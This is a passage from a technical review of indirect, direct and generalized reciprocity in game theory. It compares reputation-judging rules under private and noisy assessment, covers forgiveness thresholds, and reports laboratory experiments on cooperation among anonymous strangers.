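Sugden (1986) proposed a different solution, called standing, in which a donor does wrong only by refusing to help a recipient in good standing. Of the four rules in the table, only simple standing and stern judging distinguish between refusing a recipient in good standing and refusing one in bad standing. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) compares the same four rules.

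| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Biologists call simple standing and stern judging second-order rules because they depend on the recipient's reputation. In the terms used for records, this makes them interdependent. Under both rules, a donor can refuse to help a bad recipient and keep a good reputation, while helping a good recipient brings b at a cost of c. Cooperation is therefore stable when b > c, provided that errors are rare and everyone agrees about reputations.

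In 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa published a search through all rules of up to third order, which can also consider the donor's previous reputation. Such a rule contains eight judgments, one for each combination of the two reputations and the donor's act. Together with four instructions about when to help, this gives 2¹², or 4,096, possibilities. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, support stable and almost complete cooperation whenever b > c. They agree on five judgments:

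- Any donor who helps a good recipient is good.
- Any donor who refuses a good recipient is bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good.

The first two each cover both good and bad donors. The other three judgments can be either good or bad, which gives eight rules. Another sixteen rules let a bad player regain a good name by refusing to help a good recipient. Refusing saves the bad player c, so a good name is worth only b − c, and these rules are stable only if b > 2c.

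Glynatsi and colleagues work out exactly how much error these rules can tolerate. Suppose the community assigns the wrong reputation with probability μ, donors fail to provide intended help with probability μₑ, and a refusal passes for help with probability ε. Both stern judging and simple standing are then stable if

b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)).

b/c has to be above 1.23 if all three rates are 5%, and above 1.54 if they are 10%. Stern judging usually does better in simulations where everyone agrees, but the thresholds are equal, so it is not stable under a wider range of conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because players who depart from it lose more.

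*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same logic to groups of three players, who each decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Under the most robust rules, a good player should contribute if both others are good and withhold if exactly one is bad. Under a few of these rules, a population that starts with too many bad reputations never recovers.

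### Missing information

Observers can miss many acts without undermining cooperation, as long as they all miss the same ones. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, assume that the community sees only some acts and leaves the donor's reputation unchanged when it misses one. If it sees one act in four, each reputation lasts four times as long and is worth four times as much. This exactly offsets the lower chance that an act will be seen, so the conditions for stability don't change.

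It is more harmful if donors sometimes can't find out a recipient's reputation. For everyone to cooperate, donors must help recipients whose reputation is unknown, so a bad reputation hurts a recipient only when the donor learns of it. If donors learn a recipient's reputation with probability q, and errors are rare, cooperation requires qb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time.

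Costly punishment can reduce this requirement. Suppose good donors give up α to take β away from recipients they know to be bad. A bad reputation then lowers a player's payoff by q(b + β) on average, and players will both help and punish if this loss exceeds both c and α. If α = 1 and β = 3, donors need to know only one reputation in six. When errors are rare, there are few bad players to punish, so the community loses very little to punishment. Kim and Murase contrast this with earlier work on inaccurate reputations, where frequent punishment often left people worse off than if nobody had helped.

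In this model, whenever a donor knows a recipient's reputation, the observers know it too, so the donor can be sure they see the recipient the same way.

### One misperception

Now suppose that people form their own opinions. Everyone uses stern judging and thinks everyone else good, until Ann misreads one of Bob's acts and decides that he is bad. When she next has a chance to help him, she refuses. She thinks this is right, but observers who still think Bob good now judge her bad. Carol is one of them, so she later refuses to help Ann. Most people approve, but Dan missed the meeting between Ann and Bob and still thinks Ann good, so he judges Carol bad. He will refuse to help her, and those who approved of Carol will then judge him bad, even though only Ann has misread anything.

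Stern judging is particularly bad at containing such disagreements. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, because one thinks that help was right and the other that refusal was. If they agree about the recipient, they disagree about the donor only when exactly one of them makes a mistake. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a given person, and let e = 2μ(1 − μ) be the chance that exactly one of them misjudges an act. If everyone observes every act, then after each person has acted once as a donor, d becomes about

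d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = d + e(1 − 2d).

This is higher than d until d reaches 1/2. With a 1% error rate, two observers disagree about a quarter of the population after about 17 acts per person. Uchida and Sasaki prove that each player eventually thinks well of a random half of the others, no matter how rare errors are. A good reputation is then unrelated to good behaviour, so defectors receive as much help as anyone else.

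Simple standing can repair some disagreements. If a donor helps someone about whom two observers disagree, both judge the donor good. They disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses to help.

### The leading eight when opinions are private

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight in simulations with 50 players. The donor and recipient always saw what the donor did, and each other player saw it with probability 0.9. Each player who saw it misread it with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Players could follow one of the leading eight, always help or always refuse, and over time they tended to imitate those with higher payoffs. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5.

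*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) gives the full results. The table's two columns on opinions come from a population of 90 in which a third of the players followed the rule, a third always helped and a third always refused. The last column shows how much of the time players followed the rule when they could change strategies.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Followers judged good by followers | Defectors judged good by followers | Share of time in use |
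|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
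| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

L3 to L6 almost never last. They approve of a bad donor who refuses to help another bad player, so defectors earn good reputations by refusing to help each other. This becomes easier as the number of defectors grows, and once everyone defects, it is very hard for the population to change. L8 survives half the time, but its followers think everyone is bad and never help.

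Consistent standing does best because players get a bad rating for helping bad recipients, which stops those who help everyone from spreading. Under standing and staying, players who help everyone can take over, and defectors then exploit them. But consistent standing produces more disagreement, and its followers regard only 57% of their fellow followers as good. Cooperation rarely exceeded 65% with consistent standing available, and typically stayed below 70% under standing and staying. With any of the other five rules, players hardly cooperated.

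Even these results may overstate how well consistent standing does, since it had only two rivals. It resists both when b is between about 1.5 and 5, but Schmid found another rule that can invade it throughout this range. The two rules differ only in that, under the invading rule, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient is judged bad.

Under four of the rules (L4, stern judging, staying and judging), a single misperception can permanently split the population into two groups, even if nobody makes another. Each group thinks its own members are good and the others are bad. Under the other four rules, everyone eventually thinks well of everyone else again, but under consistent standing this can take so long that new errors accumulate first.

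### How far observers must agree

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show what these failures have in common. Suppose Carol is watching Ann decide whether to help Bob. Ann's reputation with Carol depends on Carol's opinion of Bob, but Ann knows only her own. Let h_G be the chance that Carol thinks Bob good if Ann does, and h_B the chance that Carol thinks him good if Ann doesn't. Ann should help people she thinks good and refuse those she thinks bad if, leaving aside errors in judging her,

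- under simple standing, h_G·b > c > h_B·b;
- under stern judging, (2h_G − 1)b > c > (2h_B − 1)b.

Under simple standing, helping Bob improves Ann's reputation only if Carol thinks he is good. Under stern judging, helping him also damages Ann's reputation if Carol thinks he is bad. If Ann's and Carol's opinions of Bob are independent, h_G equals h_B and neither condition can hold. Ann then does best to help everybody or nobody. Murase and Hilbe prove that no rule can make conditional cooperation evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Some mixtures of simple standing and unconditional helping can still prevent defectors from invading, but nobody knows whether they could resist other strategies.

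With b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging works only if h_G is above 2/3. If everyone sees the same acts but judges them separately, h_G is 1/2, so stern judging fails however large the benefit b is.

Simple standing does better, but it is stable only when the benefit b is small, between c and 2c. If errors are rare and everybody watches, Ann can be almost certain that others agree with her when she thinks someone is good. But when she thinks someone is bad, nearly everyone agrees with her only about half the time. The other half, she is nearly alone because she has misread something. Helping someone she thinks is bad therefore improves her reputation about half the time, which is worthwhile if b > 2c. With b = 3, players would help everyone, and defectors could then exploit them.

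A community can therefore rely on reputation instead of personal experience only if its members mostly agree on each other's reputations, or if their rule keeps disagreements from doing much damage. The proposed fixes are meant to meet one of these two conditions.

### Making opinions agree

Gossip can reduce disagreement. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe analyse, people first judge each other independently, then copy one another's opinions one at a time before the next round. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% error rate, stern judging becomes stable once copying has reduced disagreement by about 18%. At that point, about 60% of donors help. Reducing disagreement by 63% raises that share to 94%.

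The amount of gossip required grows with the population. To reduce disagreement by 18%, people must replace each of their opinions about N/10 times per round in a group of N people, or 10 times in a group of 100 and 100 times in a group of 1,000. Copying is inefficient because it spreads wrong opinions as readily as right ones. Murase and Hilbe suggest that this difficulty limits the size of groups that can rely on reputation.

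An institution that publishes one verdict on each donor avoids the problem. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model in effect assumes such an institution, since a single observer's judgment becomes everyone's. The institution doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly labels one donor in ten, stern judging is stable for b above 1.25c and 90% of donors help. If people make mistakes at the same rate but judge separately, only half of donors help, and even that is not stable. But an institution helps only if people accept its verdicts and it receives honest reports.

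Observers could instead judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. If Carol knew that Ann thought Bob bad, she could excuse Ann's refusal. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki mention this practice, called empathy, among the subjects studied with models of private reputations. Suppose opinions are otherwise independent, observers make 2% errors, and they adopt the donor's view of the recipient half the time. A simple calculation shows that, under stern judging, the share of donors who help rises from 50% to 87.5%.

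Judging donors by their own views also helps a defector who thinks everyone is bad. In the same example, observers think well of such a defector 56% of the time, so following the rule does better than defecting only if b is above about 2.8c. If observers adopt the donor's view 60% of the time, b must be above 3c. Too much empathy therefore makes defection the better strategy. People could also lie about what they think of others.

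### More forgiving judgments

Forgiveness works well between two partners who sometimes make mistakes, but it did little to help the leading eight when Schmid tested two versions of it. If observers sometimes judge a donor good who should be judged bad under the rule, cooperation falls, because each observer forgives different people, creating new disagreements. If donors sometimes help recipients they think are bad, the effect is less harmful because everyone can see the help. Cooperation sometimes rises slightly, but the leading eight still fail to establish themselves. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that disagreements about a person spread partly because they affect how others later treat that person.

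A rule that always forgives the same acts does not create this problem. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* studies which judging rules are stable when people judge privately, and finds that a rule is stable only if cooperators keep their good standing when they help someone an observer thinks is bad. Half of the leading eight, including stern judging and consistent standing, do not meet this condition. But observers who use the more lenient rules also judge people who help defectors less harshly, which is how unconditional helpers could displace standing and staying in the simulations.

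Graded scores have been more successful. Each observer keeps a score for everyone else, raises or lowers it after each act, and considers a person good if the score is above a threshold. Someone well above the threshold can keep a good reputation after a misread act. If losing it takes two misreadings in a row, and each happens 5% of the time, the chance of both is 1 in 400. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, players use standing, consistent standing or staying more than 80% of the time when these rules come with graded scores. They use L8, which produced no cooperation with simple good and bad labels, almost 70% of the time. Schmid reports high cooperation rates for all four rules.

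Graded scores do not fix L3 to L6, which still let defectors earn good reputations by refusing to cooperate with each other. Graded scores also require more observation, since a score can average out mistakes only if the observer has seen several acts by the same person.

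## Direct experience and reputation compared in one model

People often learn about a partner both from their own dealings with that partner and from watching the partner deal with others. Biologists mostly studied these two sources of information in separate models, with different games and rules, which made direct and indirect reciprocity hard to compare. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) puts both into one model, in which they differ only in whose matches a player takes into account.

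In each round, two players chosen at random from n play the donation game, and both decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Everyone else watches, but each observer misreads each player's action with probability ε. Players never misread their own partner's action. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability.

Every player thinks each of the others either good or bad, and cooperates with those they think good. Four numbers describe a player's strategy:

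- y is the chance of thinking well of someone about whom the player knows nothing.
- p is the chance of thinking well of someone who has just cooperated.
- q is the chance of thinking well of someone who has just defected, so it measures forgiveness.
- λ is the chance of taking account of a match between two other people.

A player with λ = 0 relies only on personal experience, while a player with λ = 1 goes by what the partner did in their latest match, whoever it was with. Generous tit-for-tat has λ = 0, y = p = 1 and some forgiveness. Schmid and colleagues call the same strategy with λ = 1 generous scoring.

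Observers in this model form their own opinions, so they can disagree. Such disagreements spread from person to person under the leading eight, but not in this model, because players judge others only by their actions, and a mistaken opinion of someone lasts only until that person's next match.

### The right amount of forgiveness

δ now stands for the chance that two players who have just met will meet again before the game ends. With 50 players and δ = 1/3, each player can expect about 24.5 more matches, an average of half a match with each of the other 49.

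Suppose your partners use generous tit-for-tat. Cooperating today costs you c and raises the chance that this partner cooperates at your next meeting by 1 − q. That meeting takes place with probability δ, so cooperating and defecting pay equally well if c = δb(1 − q), or

q = 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, players forgive 63% of defections.

Generous scoring differs in two ways. Your action now also affects what the n − 2 observers think of you, although less reliably. An observer sees cooperation with probability 1 − ε if you cooperate and with probability ε if you defect, a difference of 1 − 2ε. The effect also ends sooner, because your next match, with anybody, replaces today's as the basis for your reputation. Allowing for both differences, cooperating and defecting pay equally well if

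q = 1 − [(1 + (n − 2)δ) / (1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε))] · c/(δb).

With 50 players, b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a player will play again with probability 0.845, and the next partner will on average be 0.804 times as responsive as someone who never misreads. Cooperating now is therefore worth 3 × 0.845 × 0.804 × (1 − q), or about 2.04(1 − q), in the next match, where q is the share of defections that players forgive. This equals the cost of 1 when q is about 0.51. Generous tit-for-tat could not work here because a cooperator could expect only 0.3 back, even with no forgiveness.

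In a large population, the probability of forgiving a defection under generous scoring approaches 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). Glynatsi and colleagues derive the same formula for reputations on which everyone agrees, so private opinions do little harm under this rule. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 10% error rate, players in a long game forgive 58% of defections and cooperate about 94% of the time, compared with only half the time under stern judging.

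### When each kind can work

Since q can't be negative, the two formulas also give the lowest δ at which each strategy can sustain cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat needs

δ ≥ c/b,

and generous scoring needs

δ ≥ c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

The table applies this to 50 players with b = 3 and c = 1. Generous tit-for-tat requires δ = 0.333 and 24.5 further matches per player, regardless of the observers' error rate.

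| Observers' error rate (ε) | Lowest δ for generous scoring | Further matches each player must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.079 | 4.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 24.5 |
| 0.34 | 0.926 | 612.5 |
| 0.35 | None | None |

If observers make no errors, reputation requires each player to expect only half a further match on average. This equals the temptation g in the example, and no form of enforcement can work with less. Reputation keeps most of its advantage over direct experience until observers misread nearly a third of what they see, and then loses it abruptly.

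To see why, rewrite the condition for generous scoring as

δb + (n − 2)δ((1 − 2ε)b − c) ≥ c.

Without its second term, this is the condition for generous tit-for-tat. The second term is what the observers add, and it is positive only if (1 − 2ε)b is greater than c, or

ε < (1 − c/b)/2.

Above this error rate, which is 1/3 in the example, an observer's response is worth less than c even if you are certain to meet that observer next. A larger population makes the switch sharper but does not change the switching point.

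This comparison favours personal experience because it assumes that players never misread their own partners. In practice they sometimes do, as when a buyer blames a seller for a parcel that the courier lost. If players misread their own partners as often as they misread others, the thresholds become c/((1 − 2ε)b) for generous tit-for-tat and c/((n − 1)(1 − 2ε)b − (n − 2)c) for generous scoring. At ε = 0.1 they are 0.417 and 0.014. Both strategies now fail once ε exceeds 1/3, so generous scoring works wherever generous tit-for-tat does.

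One might expect players to do better by combining the two sources, but Schmid and colleagues prove that a mixture can sustain cooperation only if one of the pure strategies already can. For any λ, the gap between p and q must equal

[(1 + (n − 2)δλ) / (1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)λ)] · c/(δb).

As λ goes from 0 to 1, this gap falls steadily if δ is below 1 − 2ε and rises steadily if δ is above it, so the gap is smallest at either λ = 0 or λ = 1. The gap can't exceed 1 because p and q are probabilities, so if neither of those values of λ is feasible, no value between them is feasible either.

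Schmid and colleagues show that when errors are very rare, more complicated strategies can't lower the thresholds either. This is less clear when errors are frequent, since players who averaged several observations, as they do with graded scores, might tolerate more noise.

### Why indifference matters

Generous scoring relies on a first-order record, so in the donation game it can be a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. The later benefit from cooperating exactly offsets the immediate loss, so players would earn just as much by always defecting, or by cooperating only with people they think bad.

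Generous scoring is therefore an equalizer. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described equalizers for two players in 1997. In 2012, Press and Dyson showed that equalizers belong to a larger family, the zero-determinant strategies, which let one player force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

Generous scoring is an equalizer, so no deviation changes the deviator's payoff. It is therefore an equilibrium against every possible strategy, however much memory that strategy uses. Most earlier results on reputation covered only a limited set of alternative strategies.

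Habitual defectors don't change the incentive to cooperate much either. In the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does, so knowing that a partner will defect does not change the player's incentives. If one player in twenty always defects, cooperation earns about 5% less in return, and the others can offset this by forgiving about 48% of defections instead of 51%.

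The weakness is that players have no incentive to keep to the strategy. In the example, if the others forgive 56% of defections, a player who spends 1 on cooperating gets back only 0.90 and does best by always defecting. If they forgive 46%, the player gets back 1.10 and does best by cooperating with everyone, including known defectors. The gains from deviating are small, but a population could drift through these states. Schmid reports that simulated populations go through cycles in which conditional cooperators replace defectors, and more forgiving players then replace the conditional cooperators. In 2004 Ohtsuki found that when first-order strategies change in small steps, always defecting is the only locally stable outcome.

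Generous scoring also fails the purifiability test that Bhaskar and Thomas applied to their credit market. If cooperating were slightly more convenient on some days than others, indifferent players would decide by convenience instead of reputation, and cooperation would collapse.

Generous tit-for-tat has the same weakness, but players who rely on personal experience and have a long enough memory can instead use grim trigger against each partner, which is a strict equilibrium when δ is above c/b. Players who see only first-order records in a donation game have no strict alternative. The low threshold for generous scoring therefore makes reputation look more dependable than it is.

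Schmid and colleagues argue that players don't have to know b, c, n and ε to find the right amount of forgiveness, because simulated players come close to it by trial and imitation. That makes the strategy easier to discover but doesn't give players a reason to keep using it.

### Beyond the donation game

Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, show that generous scoring also depends on g being exactly equal to ℓ. If g and ℓ differ at all and observers sometimes make mistakes, no strategy that responds only to a partner's last action and gives any weight to third-party matches can be a Nash equilibrium, unless it ignores what the partner did.

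Defecting brings an immediate gain of g against a cooperator and ℓ against a defector, and a single rate of forgiveness can't offset both. A deviator can use past events to guess what a partner will do, then defect when the gain is larger. Takahashi's equilibrium with indifferent players avoids this problem by adjusting each player's target after every match, but his players all see the same error-free record.

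Hübner and colleagues restore the equilibrium by also letting players see what their partner's last opponent did in that match. In one simulation, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 (g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5), players always cooperated with someone who had just cooperated. They forgave a defection against a cooperator 33% of the time and a defection against a defector 67% of the time. Cheating a cooperator gains twice as much as defecting on a defector, so players punished it twice as often. Hübner and colleagues tried 100 random strategies against 49 players using this rule, and all 100 strategies earned the same average payoff.

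Strategies of this kind exist for every prisoner's dilemma if pairs meet often enough and errors are rare enough. Without errors, and with m standing for the larger of g and ℓ, the condition is

δ ≥ m / (m + 1 + (n − 2)λ).

For 50 players with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, this is 0.5 with personal experience alone and 0.02 with reputation. At λ = 1, each player has to expect m further matches, which agrees with Takahashi's requirement and exceeds the lowest possible threshold when ℓ is greater than g.

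The theorem extends to other conflicts between individual and common interest. Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium in a hawk-dove game, where a player gains by defecting on a cooperator but would rather cooperate with a defector. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so players can simply always cooperate.

These strategies are still equalizers, so players who deviate lose nothing. If everyone could see the same records, players could use the same information in the strict equilibria that Clark and colleagues describe. Hübner and colleagues' result is more valuable when players form separate opinions, because few cooperative equilibria are known for that case.

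### Which kind spreads

To see whether a population would reach these equilibria, Schmid and colleagues simulated 50 players who occasionally tried a random strategy and otherwise tended to copy more successful players, with b = 5 and c = 1. At first, everyone had to use the same λ, new strategies were rare, and observers made no mistakes. Reputation produced more cooperation when pairs met only a few times, as expected from the thresholds. Personal experience produced more when they met very often, even though reputations were accurate.

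The reason is that defectors are easier to displace when players rely on personal experience. Suppose that some players always defect and the rest cooperate conditionally, forgiving a third of defections. Schmid and colleagues' payoff formulas for large populations imply that conditional cooperators earn more than defectors only if their share of the population is above the following levels:

| Chance that a pair meets again (δ) | Personal experience | Reputation |
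|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 30% |

When players rely on personal experience, a defector can exploit each conditional cooperator once before that player learns to refuse. That one exploitation matters a lot when pairs meet only about twice, but is negligible when they meet a hundred times. Reputation prevents most of the exploitation at any δ, but conditional cooperators lose their own good reputation when they refuse to help defectors. They therefore do well together only when they are common, and at a tenth of the population they help each other only 57% of the time.

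For the same reason, reputation sustains less cooperation when players often try new strategies. At around one new strategy per generation, cooperation based on reputation fell quickly because conditional cooperators could no longer form a large majority, whereas cooperation based on personal experience hardly changed as new strategies became more frequent.

When players could choose between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the outcome depended on how often pairs met and how accurate observers were:

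| δ | ε | What players mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Defected |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | Cooperated, using reputation |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | Cooperated, using personal experience |

In the first case, generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring are both equilibria, since their thresholds are only 0.2 and 0.007, but players rarely reached either. In the second case, players cooperated about 77% of the time. Reputation lost its advantage when players saw only 1% of other people's matches.

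Schmid describes a similar pattern in an earlier simulation by Nakamaru and Kawata, whose players could also spread rumours, including false ones. Defectors won if players interacted about once or less, and players who listened to rumours did well with slightly more interactions. With many interactions, players who ignored rumours and used something like tit-for-tat lasted.

Schmid and colleagues also tested the leading eight in their model. These rules resisted both unconditional cooperators and defectors only when λ = 0, where players ignored everyone else's matches and so never misread anything.

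### Passing on good and bad treatment

People may also treat a stranger well because somebody else has just treated them well. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) add this behaviour to the model. In its pure form without forgiveness, players treat their next partner the way their last partner treated them.

Like contagion, generalized reciprocity doesn't require players to know anything about their partners. Each defection passes from one player to the next, rather than multiplying as it does under contagion. The player about to pass it on is as likely to meet you as any particular partner is to meet you again. A defection therefore comes back to you with probability δ, so the threshold for cooperation is c/b, the same as for direct reciprocity.

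Generalized reciprocity also leaves little room for forgiveness. Players can forgive at most a share

1 − (c + cδ(n − 2)) / (bδ + cδ(n − 2))

of defections. For 50 players with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this is less than 4%, compared with 63% for direct reciprocity. Your action has to pass through many people before it affects you, and each of them who forgives weakens the effect.

In the simulations, populations restricted to generalized reciprocity mostly defected, even when pairs met very often. Adding generalized reciprocity to direct and indirect reciprocity also made cooperation less common when new strategies were rare. In this setting, with δ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, players used direct reciprocity 38% of the time, indirect reciprocity 32% and generalized reciprocity 30%, and they seldom cooperated when using generalized reciprocity. Pal and colleagues found that in a population that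 cooperated through direct reciprocity, newcomers who also cooperated but passed on the treatment they received earned just as much, so they could spread by chance. Defectors could then exploit them, and once defection was common, the population seldom returned to cooperation.

More experimentation prevented much of this. When players tried a random strategy in about one update out of ten, those who cooperated through direct reciprocity dominated. With much more or much less experimentation, cooperation fell to about 50%.

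Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, also find that players who only pass on help lose to defectors. These players help defectors as much as each other, so both groups receive the same benefits, but only the players who pass on help give anything up. If some players instead help based on reputation, all three groups can coexist in a large population, though for some payoffs the players who use reputation take over. Dubey and Chakraborty assume that everybody recognises defectors. Pal and colleagues found no such lasting coexistence between generalized and indirect reciprocity, and suggest that this is because their players could also use direct reciprocity, which spreads easily when pairs meet often.

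## What people do in experiments

People, like simulated players, often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. To study people in repeated games, experimenters pay them for the points they earn and have a computer end the game at random. The chance of another round serves as δ.

### Anonymous strangers

Duffy and Ochs used a game with g = ℓ = 1 and a 90% chance of another round. Groups of 14 or 6 students played about ten such games in a session. In some sessions, partners stayed together until a game ended, while in others the computer drew new anonymous pairs every round. Cooperation was an equilibrium in both cases.

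In the first round, students in groups of 14 cooperated almost as often with changing partners (43%) as with fixed ones (48%). The gap opened as they gained experience:

| Players | Partners | Cooperation, first half of session | Second half | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Fixed | 46.2% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| 14 | Changing | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 | Fixed | 39.9% | 63.4% | 50.5% |
| 6 | Changing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 14.9% |

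Habit doesn't explain this difference. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to changing partners mid-session, cooperation dropped immediately and soon approached zero. It rose just as quickly in other groups that they switched from changing to fixed partners.

Many of the students would have cooperated if enough others had. In three extra sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single round before they would do so themselves. A third said they would never cooperate. The rest required about eight, or 62%, on average. Only 43% of students had cooperated at the start of the main sessions with changing partners, so someone with a typical requirement would soon have found that too few others were cooperating.

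Some students kept trying to cooperate, and cooperation jumped at the start of each new game, but fewer did so as the session went on. With changing partners, 22 of the 56 students in groups of 14 cooperated at least a tenth of the time in the first half of a session, and only nine did in the second half.

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more cooperation. Their subjects played in groups of four, with g = ℓ = 1/3 and a 95% chance of another round. Although subjects could not recognise their partners and learned only what happened in their own matches, they cooperated 59.5% of the time. The rate rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two.

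Camera and Casari's design favoured cooperation more than Duffy and Ochs's did. The groups were smaller, the games lasted twice as long on average, and players gave up less by cooperating. In Duffy and Ochs's game, a player who cooperates for one round gives up, whatever the partner does, as much as each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. In Camera and Casari's game, the player gives up a third of that gain.

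One way to combine these differences is to calculate what a player who always defects would earn, as a share of an honest player's earnings, if everybody else followed the contagion strategy. The table also includes Camera and Casari's sessions with groups of 14.

| Experiment | Players | Chance of another round | g and ℓ | Defector's earnings as a share of an honest player's | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
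| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 90% | 1 | 62% | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 90% | 1 | 45% | 14.9% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 95% | 1/3 | 22% | 23.6% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 95% | 1/3 | 13% | 59.5% |

Contagion would deter a selfish player from defecting in all four cases, but people cooperated more when it would do so by a wider margin. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the difference between Duffy and Ochs's two group sizes could be due to chance.

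Camera and Casari's groups of four and 14 give the cleaner comparison, because the payoffs and the chance of another round were the same. Cooperation was less than half as common in the groups of 14, though the threat of contagion was only slightly weaker. Inexperience can't fully explain the difference. The larger groups played only one game, so their members couldn't learn from earlier ones, but groups of four already cooperated 55% of the time in their first two games.

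The experiments also differed in whom people met from one game to the next. Duffy and Ochs's subjects played every game with the same group, so a bad first game could make them pessimistic about the next. Camera and Casari formed new groups for each game, and no two subjects were ever in the same group twice.

### More people in each meeting

Contagion becomes harder to sustain as the population grows. But *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) shows that it can become easier to sustain if the population stays the same but people meet in larger groups.

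Suppose 12 players split at random into meetings of n people each round. A player earns 1/(n − 1) for each other person in the meeting who cooperates, plus α for defecting. If everyone cooperates, each player therefore earns 1 per round, whatever n is.

Under the contagion strategy, a defection in a larger meeting immediately turns more people into defectors, and they spread it faster in the next round. A cheater has less time to profit, so it takes a larger α to make cheating worthwhile. Victims also have less reason to hold back, because the breakdown will spread quickly whatever they do. With δ = 0.75, contagion is an equilibrium for these values of α:

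| People per meeting | Lowest α at which victims will punish | Highest α at which players stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.65 |

Duffy and Xie find that this pattern does not always hold when players are impatient. At δ = 0.1, for example, victims need a slightly larger α to punish in meetings of three (0.0124) than in meetings of two (0.0096).

To test the theory, Duffy and Xie had people play with robots programmed to follow the contagion strategy. They explained the robots' rule to the subjects but left them to work out how quickly a defection would spread. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another.

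| People per meeting | α | Humans among the 12 players | Is contagion an equilibrium? | Cooperation by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No | 36% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | Yes | 69% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | No | 44% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | 80% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | 80% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | Yes | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

People who played only with robots responded to the incentives much as the theory predicts. With α = 0.5 and meetings of six, their cooperation rose from 73% in the first half of the session to 87% in the second. They evidently understood that if they defected, others would later defect against them.

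Cooperation collapsed when other people replaced the robots, although the payoffs were the same and contagion was still an equilibrium. Duffy and Xie conclude that people don't trust others to follow the contagion strategy. This distrust is reasonable, because if each of six people had an 80% chance of cooperating in the first round, all six would cooperate only 26% of the time. When 12 players meet in groups of six, a single defection almost certainly reaches everyone within two rounds. Larger groups therefore strengthen the threat against a cheater, but they also let one doubtful player do more damage.

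### Whether people carry out the contagion threat

Anonymous subjects may cooperate out of generosity, or because they hope others will, rather than because they are relying on contagion. Testing for contagion therefore requires looking at what subjects do after someone cheats them.

In Camera and Casari's groups of four, the average subject reacted roughly as the contagion strategy requires. After a partner defected, the chance that the subject would cooperate fell by 43 to 55 percentage points, and it had not recovered five periods later. The whole group saw the random number that determined whether the game would continue, so players could have used it to agree on an amnesty like Ellison's, but there was no sign that they did.

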